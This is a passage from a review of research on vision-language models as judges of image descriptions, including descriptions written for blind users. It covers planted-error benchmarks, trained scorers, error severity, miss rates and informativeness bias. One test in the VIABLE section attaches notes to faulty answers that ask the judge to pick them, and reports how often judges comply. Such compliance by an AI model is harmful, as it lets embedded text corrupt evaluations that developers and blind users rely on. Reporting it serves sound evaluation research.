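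The team selected these examples to illustrate the contrast, and nobody graded the reasons systematically. People could choose whether to give reasons, so the human comments come only from raters who did. The models were asked for a justification but not for evidence. The team proposes requiring timestamps or references to scenes, which software or a person could check against the narration. They also propose giving less weight to raters whose reasons are generic or incorrect. For now, they recommend using models as a first filter and having people review selected descriptions and explain how to improve them.

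### Planted failures in answers for blind users

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested the ability to identify faults. Its benchmark concerns visual assistance, in which a BLV person asks a question about a video and an AI model answers. It covers walking outdoors, finding objects and information indoors, and handling objects at close range. The team turned 10,595 questions with reference answers into 312,365 test cases, using the following 12 types of failure.

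| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or attribute; wrong position or direction; misread text or missed detail; important visible information left out |
| Reasoning | Steps missing or out of order; guess stated as fact; contradiction within the answer |
| Action | Unsafe advice; nothing the user can act on; no request for clarification when the image is unclear |
| Interaction | Repetitive or irrelevant content; answer cut off |

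The standard is synthetic because Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote reference answers to contain one or two chosen failures, for instance by leaving out a seating area and declaring the path safe. Two of the researchers checked 200 rewritten answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%. Neither blind and low-vision people nor accessibility experts set the labels.

The benchmark tests validity, fairness and stability. For validity, the judge receives images, the question and the faulty answer, and names up to two types of failure. For fairness, it chooses between two answers, shown in both orders. For stability, it repeats the same diagnosis three times. It also receives faulty answers with an added note, such as a request to select that answer. Zhao and colleagues tested two commercial judges from 2026 and five open models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. The table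 gives percentages of cases, and a choice counts only if the judge made it in both orders.

| Judge | Named the single planted failure | Chose the reference over a faulty answer | Chose a padded answer over the reference | Chose its own answer over the reference | Same diagnosis in three runs | Chose the answer with the added note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 2.9 | 94.2 | 65.9 | 9.4 |
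| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9 | 50.2 | 4.1 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6 | 27.5 | 30.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0 | 34.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 41.3 | 53.2 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1 | 34.8 | 80.3 | 70.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6 | 32.0 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 54.9 | 60.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 84.7 | 33.5 |

No judge did well on everything. GPT-5.4 was the best at naming failures but gave the same diagnosis all three times in only about two-thirds of cases. The open models were much weaker at diagnosis, and Kimi-VL-A3B did worse than the 16.7% expected from naming two of the 12 types at random. When answers contained two planted failures, GPT-5.4 named both in 20.6% of cases, and no open model did so in more than 4%.

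Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its diagnosis in 87.6% of cases, but most of its diagnoses were wrong. It also chose whichever answer came second in about half of the pairs that tested the effect of order.

Even the two commercial judges did poorly on three types of failure: leaving out important information, contradicting oneself, and failing to ask for clarification. GPT-5 showed a similar weakness on omissions in descriptions of art. The poor results on contradictions are more surprising, because a judge can find contradictions without looking at the image.

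### Why the benchmark may understate the judges

A judge can detect a fault and still score low on naming failures, because the types overlap. An answer that falsely calls a path clear could count as unsafe advice, a wrong object or an omission, and a judge that detects the obstacle but assigns the wrong labels gets no credit. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a person would choose the intended label, so getting half right could be far below the human level or fairly close to it.

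Omissions are especially ambiguous because the judge does not receive the reference answer when it diagnoses a failure. If the rewritten answer no longer mentions a seating area, the judge must decide whether that detail was essential or one of many that a short answer can leave out. GPT-5.4 also consistently chose the reference over a faulty answer in only 65.4% of pairs. This is stronger evidence of a real weakness, because choosing between two answers avoids the problem of labels.

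Zhao and colleagues measured how often judges preferred their own answers to a reference answer. They treated the reference as the better answer, but nobody compared the quality of the two. GPT-5.4 may have chosen its own answer in 94.2% of pairs partly because that answer was more complete or better organised. To separate favouritism from quality, people would need to rate the same pairs without knowing who wrote each answer.

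The diagnosis test also contains only faulty answers, so it measures how often a judge identifies a planted failure but not how often it would wrongly report one in a good answer. A judge that raised too many false alarms could frustrate developers as much as one that missed errors. Zhao and colleagues add that natural failures may be subtler and harder to tell apart than planted ones.

### A judge that gathers evidence

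Zhao and colleagues then tried to improve the judges by further training Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples from the benchmark, but this barely helped. On the indoor questions, its accuracy at naming a single failure rose from 23.65% to 23.90%. Caption metrics such as ITIScore agreed substantially more with people after training on human ratings, but the tasks and labels are too different to say why the results differ.

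A system that splits the judge's work into four stages had more success. It first checks the text alone for repetition and missing endings. It then runs separate vision tools that detect objects, estimate distances and track movement. The judge uses this evidence to check the answer for failures of perception, reasoning and action, in that order. Finally, the system keeps the judge's two highest-confidence diagnoses.

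Across the three scenarios, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at naming single failures by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 2.4 to 6.0. GPT-5.4 still reached only 52.5% on the indoor questions. In a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, splitting the work into stages mattered more than the vision tools. The full system scored 29.8% on average, compared with 25.9% without the tools and 21.1% without the stages. The full system was slower, taking 64 to 124 seconds per case, compared with about 13.5 seconds for the plain judge.

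A better diagnosis should also help a model improve its answer. Zhao and colleagues had models rewrite answers using feedback from either the plain judge or the staged system. Two of the researchers then compared the rewritten answers with the originals, 100 per scenario. They preferred the rewritten answer more often when the feedback came from the staged system, by 27 percentage points for indoor questions and 15 for handling objects, but by only 3 for walking, where mistakes can be most dangerous.

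In a small pilot, two BLV people each compared 20 pairs of rewritten answers by voice call. Across the 40 comparisons, they preferred the answers based on the staged system in 67.5% and those based on the plain judge in 17.5%, with ties in the rest. They rated how clear, helpful, actionable and safe the answers seemed, without checking them against the video.

### Walking directions and the ratings of sighted people

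In *VIABLE*'s diagnosis tests, the correct label is known because a model planted the failure. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment*, instead collected ratings of VLM answers with no planted errors. Each answer responds to a request, such as for help entering a named shop, and gives clock directions, distances in steps and warnings about obstacles. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the requests and sighted annotators filtered them, so the requests were largely guesses about what BLV people would ask.

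Six BLV people rated answers in interviews. Two of them and two new participants then rated answers online with a screen reader. Twenty-five sighted annotators stood in for BLV users and each rated 100 answers on seven dimensions: accuracy of direction, accuracy of distance, safety, sufficiency, conciseness, hallucination and overall quality. Two or three people rated each answer, and the team averaged their scores.

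The direction and distance scales count errors, so an answer with no wrong directions gets a 5, one with a single wrong direction gets a 4, and so on. Hallucination is a yes-or-no question that covers repetition and illogically ordered steps as well as invented content, the usual meaning of the term.

The BLV participants most often gave an overall score of 4 out of 5, while the sighted annotators' overall scores leaned toward "needs significant improvement". The groups rated different answers, so their scores are not directly comparable. But this difference would be expected if the sighted annotators could see wrong directions and distances that the BLV participants could not check.

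The sighted annotators' overall score correlated strongly with sufficiency (0.85) but only weakly with the hallucination rating (0.35). Kim and colleagues attribute the low correlation partly to the different scales. Even so, a judge trained to predict only the overall score could learn to give full answers high scores without learning to give false ones low scores.

### Existing metrics and a trained scorer

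Older metrics had almost no correlation with the ratings of blind and low-vision (BLV) participants. CLIPScore had a Kendall coefficient of −0.02 with BLV ratings of walking directions, compared with 0.51 with sighted people's ratings of short captions in Flickr8K-Expert. The best existing metric in that comparison, based on the model BLIP, had a coefficient of 0.10 with BLV ratings. The coefficient stayed at 0.10 after Kim and colleagues trained the metric further on about 11,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o mini.

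The correlations were low partly because the blind and low-vision participants rated how usable the text seemed, not how well it matched the image. With only eight participants, individual differences would lower the correlations further.

The team's main proposal is a scorer called MULTI-TAP. First, they attach a small component to a VLM and train both to predict people's overall ratings of captions and generated images. Then they freeze the VLM and fit a linear formula to its internal representation for each of the seven dimensions. The scorer outputs numbers directly instead of writing out a judgement, which cut the running time on 14,000 captions from 90 hours for a prompted 8-billion-parameter model to about two hours.

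On Flickr8K-Expert, MULTI-TAP reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.59, about the same as G-VEval, which is based on GPT-4o. InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward, an existing scorer built on a VLM of similar size, reached 0.17 to 0.26 depending on the prompt. Llama 3.2 (2024), an 11-billion-parameter VLM that was simply asked for a rating, reached 0.05 with one prompt and −0.08 with another. Small differences in wording affected its results, but neither prompt made it a usable judge of short captions.

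MULTI-TAP was less successful on walking directions. It agreed with people more closely than VisionReward, an existing scorer with several dimensions, but VisionReward is designed to rate generated images and videos. Kim and colleagues describe MULTI-TAP's performance on the navigation data as limited and blame a shortage of reliable training data from people. They trained the seven scores for walking directions on labels from GPT-4o mini, then compared the results with sighted people's ratings. The scorer could therefore have learned GPT-4o mini's mistakes about directions and distances.

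There is some reason to expect such mistakes. Kim and colleagues noticed that VLMs sometimes gave directions such as 8 o'clock, which is behind the walker and cannot appear in an ordinary photograph. The models seemed to describe a position within the picture instead of a direction from the walker's viewpoint, which would have been 10 o'clock. A judge that reads pictures the same way could accept the wrong direction as accurate.

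## Tests with planted factual errors

A judge that accepts wrong directions can still correlate well with people across a large collection. To find such weaknesses, researchers change one detail in a correct description and compare the scores before and after. Suppose people and a judge both give 90 out of 100 to "A man in a yellow shirt plays tennis", and people's score falls to 35 when "yellow" becomes "purple". If the judge's score falls to 75, it detected the error but penalised it much less than people did. If its score stays at 90, it either missed the error or gave it no weight. Because only one detail changed, any difference in score comes from that error. Unlike a correlation, this method shows which errors the judge penalises differently from people.

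### Early robustness checks

In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) used this method on metrics that preceded today's prompted judges. They collected 204 descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles, and at least three sighted people rated each one. They altered the descriptions, images or articles in ten ways, all of which should lower the score. For one check, GPT-4 put wrong colours, clothes or ages into 153 of the descriptions, for example by changing a T-shirt to a sweatshirt. Other checks replaced names, shuffled the words or repeated the whole description.

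Most of the metrics had a correlation of about 0.4 with the human ratings, but all of them scored some of the worsened descriptions higher than the originals. One metric, Frozen, scores a description by how predictable a language model finds it, given the image. It lowered the score for 71% of held-out descriptions when they had a wrong colour, garment or age, but never when the description was repeated. A metric based on CLIP lowered the score for 89% of the descriptions with a wrong detail and 66% of the repeated ones. Choosing a metric by correlation alone would have ruled out InstructBLIP, which had the weakest correlation with the human ratings, about 0.2, but seemed more sensitive to the alterations than similar metrics with higher correlations.

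### How people and models weigh four kinds of error

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, measured how heavily prompted models penalise particular errors. Two native speakers wrote a Chinese description for each of eight photographs of people. They then made four false versions of each description, changing a single Chinese character each time to give the wrong gender, age, clothing colour or type of clothing. For a photograph of a man playing tennis in a yellow shirt, the false versions described a woman, a boy, a purple shirt and a coat. The changes were deliberately large to avoid borderline cases, such as whether a shirt was red or orange.

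Twenty-five university students rated the false versions on a slider from 0 to 100, without being told that they contained errors. They saw the photograph half the time and the correct description the other half. GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, did both tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images, did only the task with the correct description. The table gives average scores, calculated from the effects reported by Sun and colleagues. Lower scores mean that the rater considered the error more severe.

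| Error | People, photograph | GPT-4o, photograph | Doubao, photograph | People, text only | GPT-4o, text only | Doubao, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 | 26 | 70 | 44 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 | 38 | 79 | 62 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 | 51 | 78 | 66 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 | 59 | 87 | 70 |

People considered gender and colour errors much worse than the other two. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models also gave gender errors their lowest scores, but they scored colour errors no lower than age errors. Relative to the other error types, most of the models were therefore strict on gender and lenient on colour. GPT-4o was nevertheless more lenient than people on both. With the photograph, it scored gender errors 11 points higher than people did and colour errors 15 points higher, but age errors 7 points lower.

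Doubao came closest to the human order. It matched the order exactly in the text task, and with the photograph it differed only in the order of age and clothing type, which people rated almost equally. But its four averages with the photograph spanned only 14 points, compared with 28 for people. A developer who used Doubao to compare a captioning model prone to gender errors with one prone to age errors would see a much smaller difference than people would.

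Sun and colleagues recommend DeepSeek-V3 as the best of the four evaluators, although it was not given the photographs. In the text task, where models received a correct description instead of the photograph, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the ratings of people who saw the photographs. GPT-4o and Doubao reached 0.67 and 0.75 in this task, but only 0.51 and 0.54 when given the photographs. A trustworthy reference therefore seems to have helped these two models more than the image did, but someone has to write one for each image. With 32 descriptions in each condition, these figures are imprecise, and the true value for DeepSeek-V3 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

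### Why were the models lenient on colour?

Sun and colleagues suggest that people penalise gender errors because of social norms, and that models have learned these norms from text. They attribute people's sensitivity to colour to the brain, which processes colour separately from other properties of objects. On their account, models lack this perceptual basis.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and an inability to see colours cannot account for the text task. GPT-4o gave colour errors an average of 79 there, although it only had to compare the word "yellow" in one description with "purple" in the other. The leniency must come from how much colour counts in the model's grading. Sun and colleagues could still be right that a lack of perception is the underlying cause, since people may picture the shirt as they read. A simpler possibility is that the model treats the shirt's colour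 as a minor detail because both sentences still describe the same man playing tennis.

The prompt may also have made the models more lenient in the text task, because they had to consider how close the two texts were in meaning and how much information the texts shared. The texts differed by a single character. GPT-4o's averages were 28 to 34 points higher in this task than in the photograph task. People's averages differed by no more than 6 points between the two tasks, and people were stricter on colour and clothing type when they saw the photograph.

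Groups of people also differ in which errors they consider worst. In a 2020 experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, online participants who saw the correct description alongside the image considered colour errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. Sun and colleagues' participants ranked the errors differently, so a model that matched one group's ranking would not have matched the other's.

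Nobody rated the correct descriptions in the 2025 experiment, so it can show how severely a judge treats one error compared with another, but not how often the judge misses an error completely.

### Miss rates for four judges from 2026

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) chose 600 questions and requests about images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each one, then altered the answers in 18 ways, which fall into four groups. Judges assessed both the original and the altered answers.

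| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Objects, attributes, positions, invented or missing details, vaguer wording | Strawberries become raspberries |
| Semantic interpretation | Mood, cultural details, internal consistency | A kimono becomes a sari |
| Visual reasoning | Numbers, order of events, causes, chart readings, unsupported claims | Three dogs become five |
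| Long-form writing | Fit between a longer text and the picture, its theme or its tone | Snow appears in an account of a sunny beach |

Annotators checked the results and kept 1,253 alterations that should lower the score and 473 changes, such as rewordings, that should not affect it.

Khan and colleagues had judges score one answer at a time, compare the original answer with the altered one, or score the altered answer with the original as a reference. For single scoring, they used either a plain prompt or one that asked for separate scores for qualities such as trustworthiness and visual grounding. A result counted as a miss if the judge gave both answers the same score in single scoring, did not choose the original in a comparison, or gave the altered answer a perfect score when it had the reference. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the change did not affect the result.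 This percentage should be low for real errors and high for harmless changes.

| Format | Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain prompt | Real error | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| | Harmless | 43.4 | 47.8 | 43.1 | 50.0 |
| One answer, separate qualities | Real error | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| | Harmless | 36.0 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
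| Comparison, separate qualities | Real error | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| | Harmless | 12.7 | 22.2 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| One answer with reference | Real error | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| | Harmless | 17.3 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 26.1 |

With the plain prompt, the judges left the score unchanged for about a third to almost half of the real errors. Errors in visual grounding and semantic interpretation were the hardest to judge in single answers, and comparing two answers made both much easier to judge. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two answers on each quality separately as the most reliable format.

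The figures for harmless changes make that recommendation less convincing. When GPT-5.4 scored separate qualities, its scores changed about as often for harmless changes as for real errors, staying the same for 28.4% and 28.2% of them respectively. Khan and colleagues count a miss only if all the relevant scores stay the same, so asking for several scores makes it more likely that at least one will change for any reason. Their measure also records any change in a score, not only a fall, so the judges probably leave more errors unpenalised than the table suggests.

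Comparisons have a similar problem. Gemini chose the original over a version with a real error in 88% of cases. If Khan and colleagues used the same measure for harmless rewordings, Gemini also chose the original over those in about 87% of cases. Some of its apparent skill at finding errors could then be a preference for the original wording, which Gemini itself had written.

The miss rates also include alterations that aren't factual errors. About a tenth of the alterations made an answer vaguer or less complete without making it false, for instance by calling a tabby cat a "feline". A judge grading only factual accuracy could reasonably leave the score unchanged in these cases.

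The task was unusually easy because the altered answer differed from the reference only in the planted error. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a paraphrase, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Real descriptions differ from a reference much more than a paraphrase does.

### Checking a description sentence by sentence

Planted errors may also differ from the errors models make on their own. In *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) collected such errors by having 14 VLMs describe 100 photographs from DOCCI, the source of CapArena's photographs. Five annotators checked each of the 10,216 sentences against the photograph and explained any error they found. A sentence counted as incorrect if most of them considered it false or impossible to verify. For example, a description of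 a mural put the number 16 on the side of a racing car instead of the front and mentioned a chequered flag that wasn't there. The share of correct sentences ranged from 46% for MiniGPT-4, an early open model, to 97% for GPT-4o.

The team then trained a judge, VNLI-Critique, on similar annotations of other descriptions. It is based on PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, and has 10 billion parameters. It is given the photograph, a sentence to check, and the preceding text, which shows what words like "it" refer to. It outputs yes or no for whether the sentence fits the photograph, and can explain what is wrong with an incorrect sentence.

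The table below compares it with prompted models from 2024 and 2025 on the team's own collection and two others. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect sentences, so a judge that accepts every sentence scores poorly even if most are correct.

| Judge | Gordon and colleagues' photographs | M-HalDetect, other photographs | CHOCOLATE, charts |
|---|---|---|---|
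| VNLI-Critique | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

VNLI-Critique is clearly ahead on descriptions like those it was trained on, but its lead almost disappears on M-HalDetect, and on charts it falls behind all three prompted models. It also had no clear advantage over Gemini and GPT-4o in ranking the 14 models that wrote the descriptions by their share of correct sentences. All three judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.98 with the human ranking.

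Locating errors lets a developer check, correct or delete particular sentences, which a single score does not. Gordon and colleagues tested this kind of correction on two large collections of AI-written captions. VNLI-Critique flagged sentences as wrong and explained why, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote them. People then checked both versions. In one collection, 15% of the flagged sentences were correct before rewriting and 61% were correct afterward. In the other, the share rose from 24% to 75%.

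A sentence-by-sentence check also has gaps that a good overall score would not have. It can't detect omissions, and like many radiology graders, it gives minor and serious errors the same weight. When a long sentence makes several claims, a single verdict doesn't show which one is false, although the written explanation may.

### Not seeing an error or not weighing it

An unchanged score can mean that the judge did not detect the error or that it detected the error but gave it little weight. The leniency on colour in the text task is a clear case of low weighting, because the judge could read both colours. Khan and colleagues looked for further cases by having a second model search their Gemini judge's written reasons for any mention of an error. The judge sometimes mentioned an error without changing the score, most often when scoring single answers, but counting these cases as successes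 improved the results only slightly. Low weighting therefore seems to explain a minority of the misses, including those where a judge recognises an error and still chooses the richer text. However, the written reasons are imperfect evidence, since a judge may detect an error without mentioning it.

Gordon and colleagues provide better evidence that models fail to detect errors. They told several models that a sentence was wrong and asked them to explain the error, so the models didn't have to judge how much it mattered. On the team's own collection, human annotators accepted 73% of GPT-4o's explanations and 65% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

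Newer models still have trouble reading images correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them with images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). A description of a room or a street is full of positions and counts, so a judge with the same weaknesses would have trouble checking it.

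More reasoning barely helped on vision tasks. The researchers measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly on every attempt. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased this rate from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that more reasoning helped their judges score descriptions and other answers one at a time but generally made comparisons worse.

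The 73% figure describes the causes of wrong answers, not how often the models were wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, even though the researchers had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong. The two weakest models produced almost a third of the failed attempts, so the figure is less informative about the best ones. The causes are also approximate, because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned them. A second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

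Answering a question about an image is also easier in one respect than judging a description, because the question points to the detail that matters. A judge with a 200-word description has to decide which of dozens of details to check. It may be able to see that the shirt is yellow but never check the colour. High scores on image benchmarks don't rule this out, and Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) question how far such scores reflect reliance on visual evidence in *Seeing without Looking*.

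A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the judge to score each altered description, list any errors in it, and answer a direct question about the altered detail, such as what colour the shirt is in the image. A judge that lists the error but doesn't lower the score needs clearer instructions about severity. If it names the right colour when asked but leaves the error off its list, checking each sentence separately might help. A judge that gets the colour wrong needs better vision, and changing the scoring instructions probably won't make up for that.

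## Preference for informative answers over correct ones

Judges can also let a false detail pass because it makes a text look richer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) call this informativeness bias in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. They define informativeness as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, such as explanation, facts or context. Unlike the sense used so far, this definition includes false details, and a reader can judge informativeness from the text alone.

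In one of their examples, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly points out that no name is visible. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the second answer, but when the team asked it the question directly, it replied that the image didn't show the name.

### What the image adds

Zou and colleagues first measured how much judges gain from the image. The image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it, where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the answer that people preferred. They used two benchmarks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) supplied 7,756 pairs of answers to questions and instructions about images, including charts, maths problems and captioning tasks. Six of that paper's authors, instructed to disregard length,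 chose the better answers. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, all of which several smaller models got wrong.

| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with image | Without image | Image reliance score | Image reliance score, VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.28 | 62.46 | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | 65.48 | −0.13 | 1.88 |
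| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 | −1.01 | 2.52 |

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the first benchmark by only one point, and two open models did slightly better without it. Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges make almost no use of the images. But the change in overall accuracy does not show how many individual verdicts changed. If removing the image turned 20 of 100 verdicts from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only one point, even though 39 verdicts had depended on the image.

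Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) raise this objection in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, where they tested nine judges on written reasoning about charts and other images. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when a blank replaced the image, but in only 57% when a different image did. Reacting to a missing image therefore differs from using what the image shows. In a better test, the judge sees the original image and scores both a correct explanation and a copy with one false visual claim. A judge that ignored the image would favour the correct version at most half the time. On the two larger datasets, judges beat that rate in 15 of 18 combinations of judge and dataset. GPT-4o averaged 65% over all four datasets, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge tested, averaged 87%. These results show that most of the judges use the image, but many are far from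 reliable in doing so.

### The gap between two groups of pairs

To measure informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair, without the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. They then split the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. The second group, where informativeness is misleading, makes up 32% of *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. The bias is the judge's accuracy in the first group minus its accuracy in the second.

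For GPT-4o, the gap was 59 points. If a is its accuracy in the first group and b its accuracy in the misleading group, then

0.68a + 0.32b = 66.45 and a − b = 59.

Replacing b with a − 59 gives a = 66.45 + 0.32 × 59 = 85.3, so b = 26.3. Zou and colleagues report the same figures. When the more informative answer was the worse one, GPT-4o was right only 26.3% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the more informative answer were better in half the cases and worse in the other half, its accuracy would be the average of the two figures, or about 56%.

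A rule that always picked the more informative answer would be right in 68% of the original pairs without using the image. None of the eight judges Zou and colleagues tested did better with an ordinary prompt, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. A low image reliance score therefore partly reflects the benchmark, because its texts give away much of the answer. The image helped all the judges more in the misleading group, and removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

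More informative answers are usually longer, so some of the gap could come from a preference for length. To check this, the team had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, but no new information, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length alone cannot explain the gap, but the remaining bias may be overstated. The padded answer was usually the less informative one, and a judge could reasonably reject it for its repetition even when people had preferred the original version.

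### How much of the gap is bias?

Zou and colleagues treat people as having no informativeness bias, which is true by definition because the benchmark compares people's choices with themselves. A second annotator would probably show a gap. Suppose both annotators prefer the more informative answer in 68 of 100 pairs but disagree on 20 pairs. Because their totals are equal, ten disagreements must be on pairs where the first annotator chose the more informative answer, and ten on pairs where the first annotator chose the less informative one. The second annotator would then match the first in 58 of 68 pairs (85%) when the first chose the more informative answer and in 22 of 32 (69%) when the first did not. That is a gap of about 17 points, even though both annotators choose the more informative answer equally often.

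The same calculation for a judge with GPT-4o's overall accuracy gives a gap of about 28 points. Roughly half of GPT-4o's 59-point gap could therefore come from ordinary disagreement, which lowers accuracy more in the smaller group. The rest reflects a stronger preference for informative answers than people have, since GPT-4o's accuracies imply that it chose the more informative answer in about 82% of pairs, compared with 68% for people. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal had a gap of 29.5 points but chose the more informative answer in about 66% of pairs, slightly less often than people, so its gap is poor evidence of a bias.

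GPT-4o's informativeness labels seem sound. Human annotators rated 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with the labels on 91% and 94% of pairs, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88. The labels for the better answer are more worrying, because Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the original human choices and corrected them by hand without reporting how many they changed. In one published example, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a street scene to one that called them too many to count, although the photograph shows far more than 27. Evidently, a specific but false answer can mislead people as well as models.

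Most of the pairs are answers to questions, which usually need only a short reply. A description is supposed to be detailed, so the more informative text may be the better one more often, and the misleading group could be smaller for descriptions. But the benchmarks also include some requests for descriptions, and the same failure occurs there.

### Answering correctly and choosing wrongly

One such request was for a meticulous account of a picture of a cat on a laptop. The better answer was short and accurate. The other mentioned the cat's alert ears and the contrast between its fur and the silver computer, but the laptop was black. Phi-4-multimodal preferred the second answer and listed the silver colour among the details missing from the first. In its own description of the picture, the model called the laptop black.

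GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a photograph of a book. When asked what was written at the top of the left page, it read the heading correctly. As a judge, however, it rejected the answer that gave this heading, on the grounds that the heading was on the right page, which is what the longer, incorrect answer claimed. Zou and colleagues describe judges as choosing the more informative answer even when they can detect its errors. In these two cases, the judges seem to have accepted a false claim in the text as a fact about the image, rather than detecting the error and choosing the answer anyway.

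Zou and colleagues illustrate this pattern with examples but don't report how common it is. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured something similar. They altered a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour, a count or a position, and left the reasoning and style intact. Each judge model compared the two versions and also answered the question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to favour the correct version in 30.5% of pairs. In 16.4% of all pairs, it failed despite answering the question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, the figures were 23.5% and 14.1%.

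Both versions were about equally informative, so a preference for more informative answers cannot explain these failures. The judges could extract the right information from the image but did not apply it when grading. Further training on answers with planted visual errors cut Flex-Judge's failures to 14.3% of pairs. In 7.6% of all pairs, it still failed even though it could extract the right information. The test used the same kind of alteration as the training, so the improvement may be smaller for errors that models make on their own.

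### BIRCH

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference, but this slightly lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% in the misleading group and fell from 85.3% to 80.7% in the other group, because the judge began to reject true details that its own answer did not mention. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked an answer down for saying that a car was electric or hybrid, although the picture showed a charging cable plugged into the car.

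Zou and colleagues therefore designed BIRCH, in which the judge builds a reference out of the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects errors, and removes unsupported claims with a note explaining why. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 and the image doesn't settle the model, the revision says "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model is uncertain.
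2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps the valid details from both.
3. In a second run, it compares the original answers with the anchor, with the image still in view, and chooses the better one.

The table shows accuracy on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* before and after BIRCH.

| Judge | Overall | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias |
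|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

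BIRCH improved accuracy in both groups, so it does more than bias judges against detail. Overall accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and both benchmarks, generally more for judges with better vision. BIRCH needs no training, but its extra run roughly doubles the judging time, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair for LLaVA-OneVision on one GPU.
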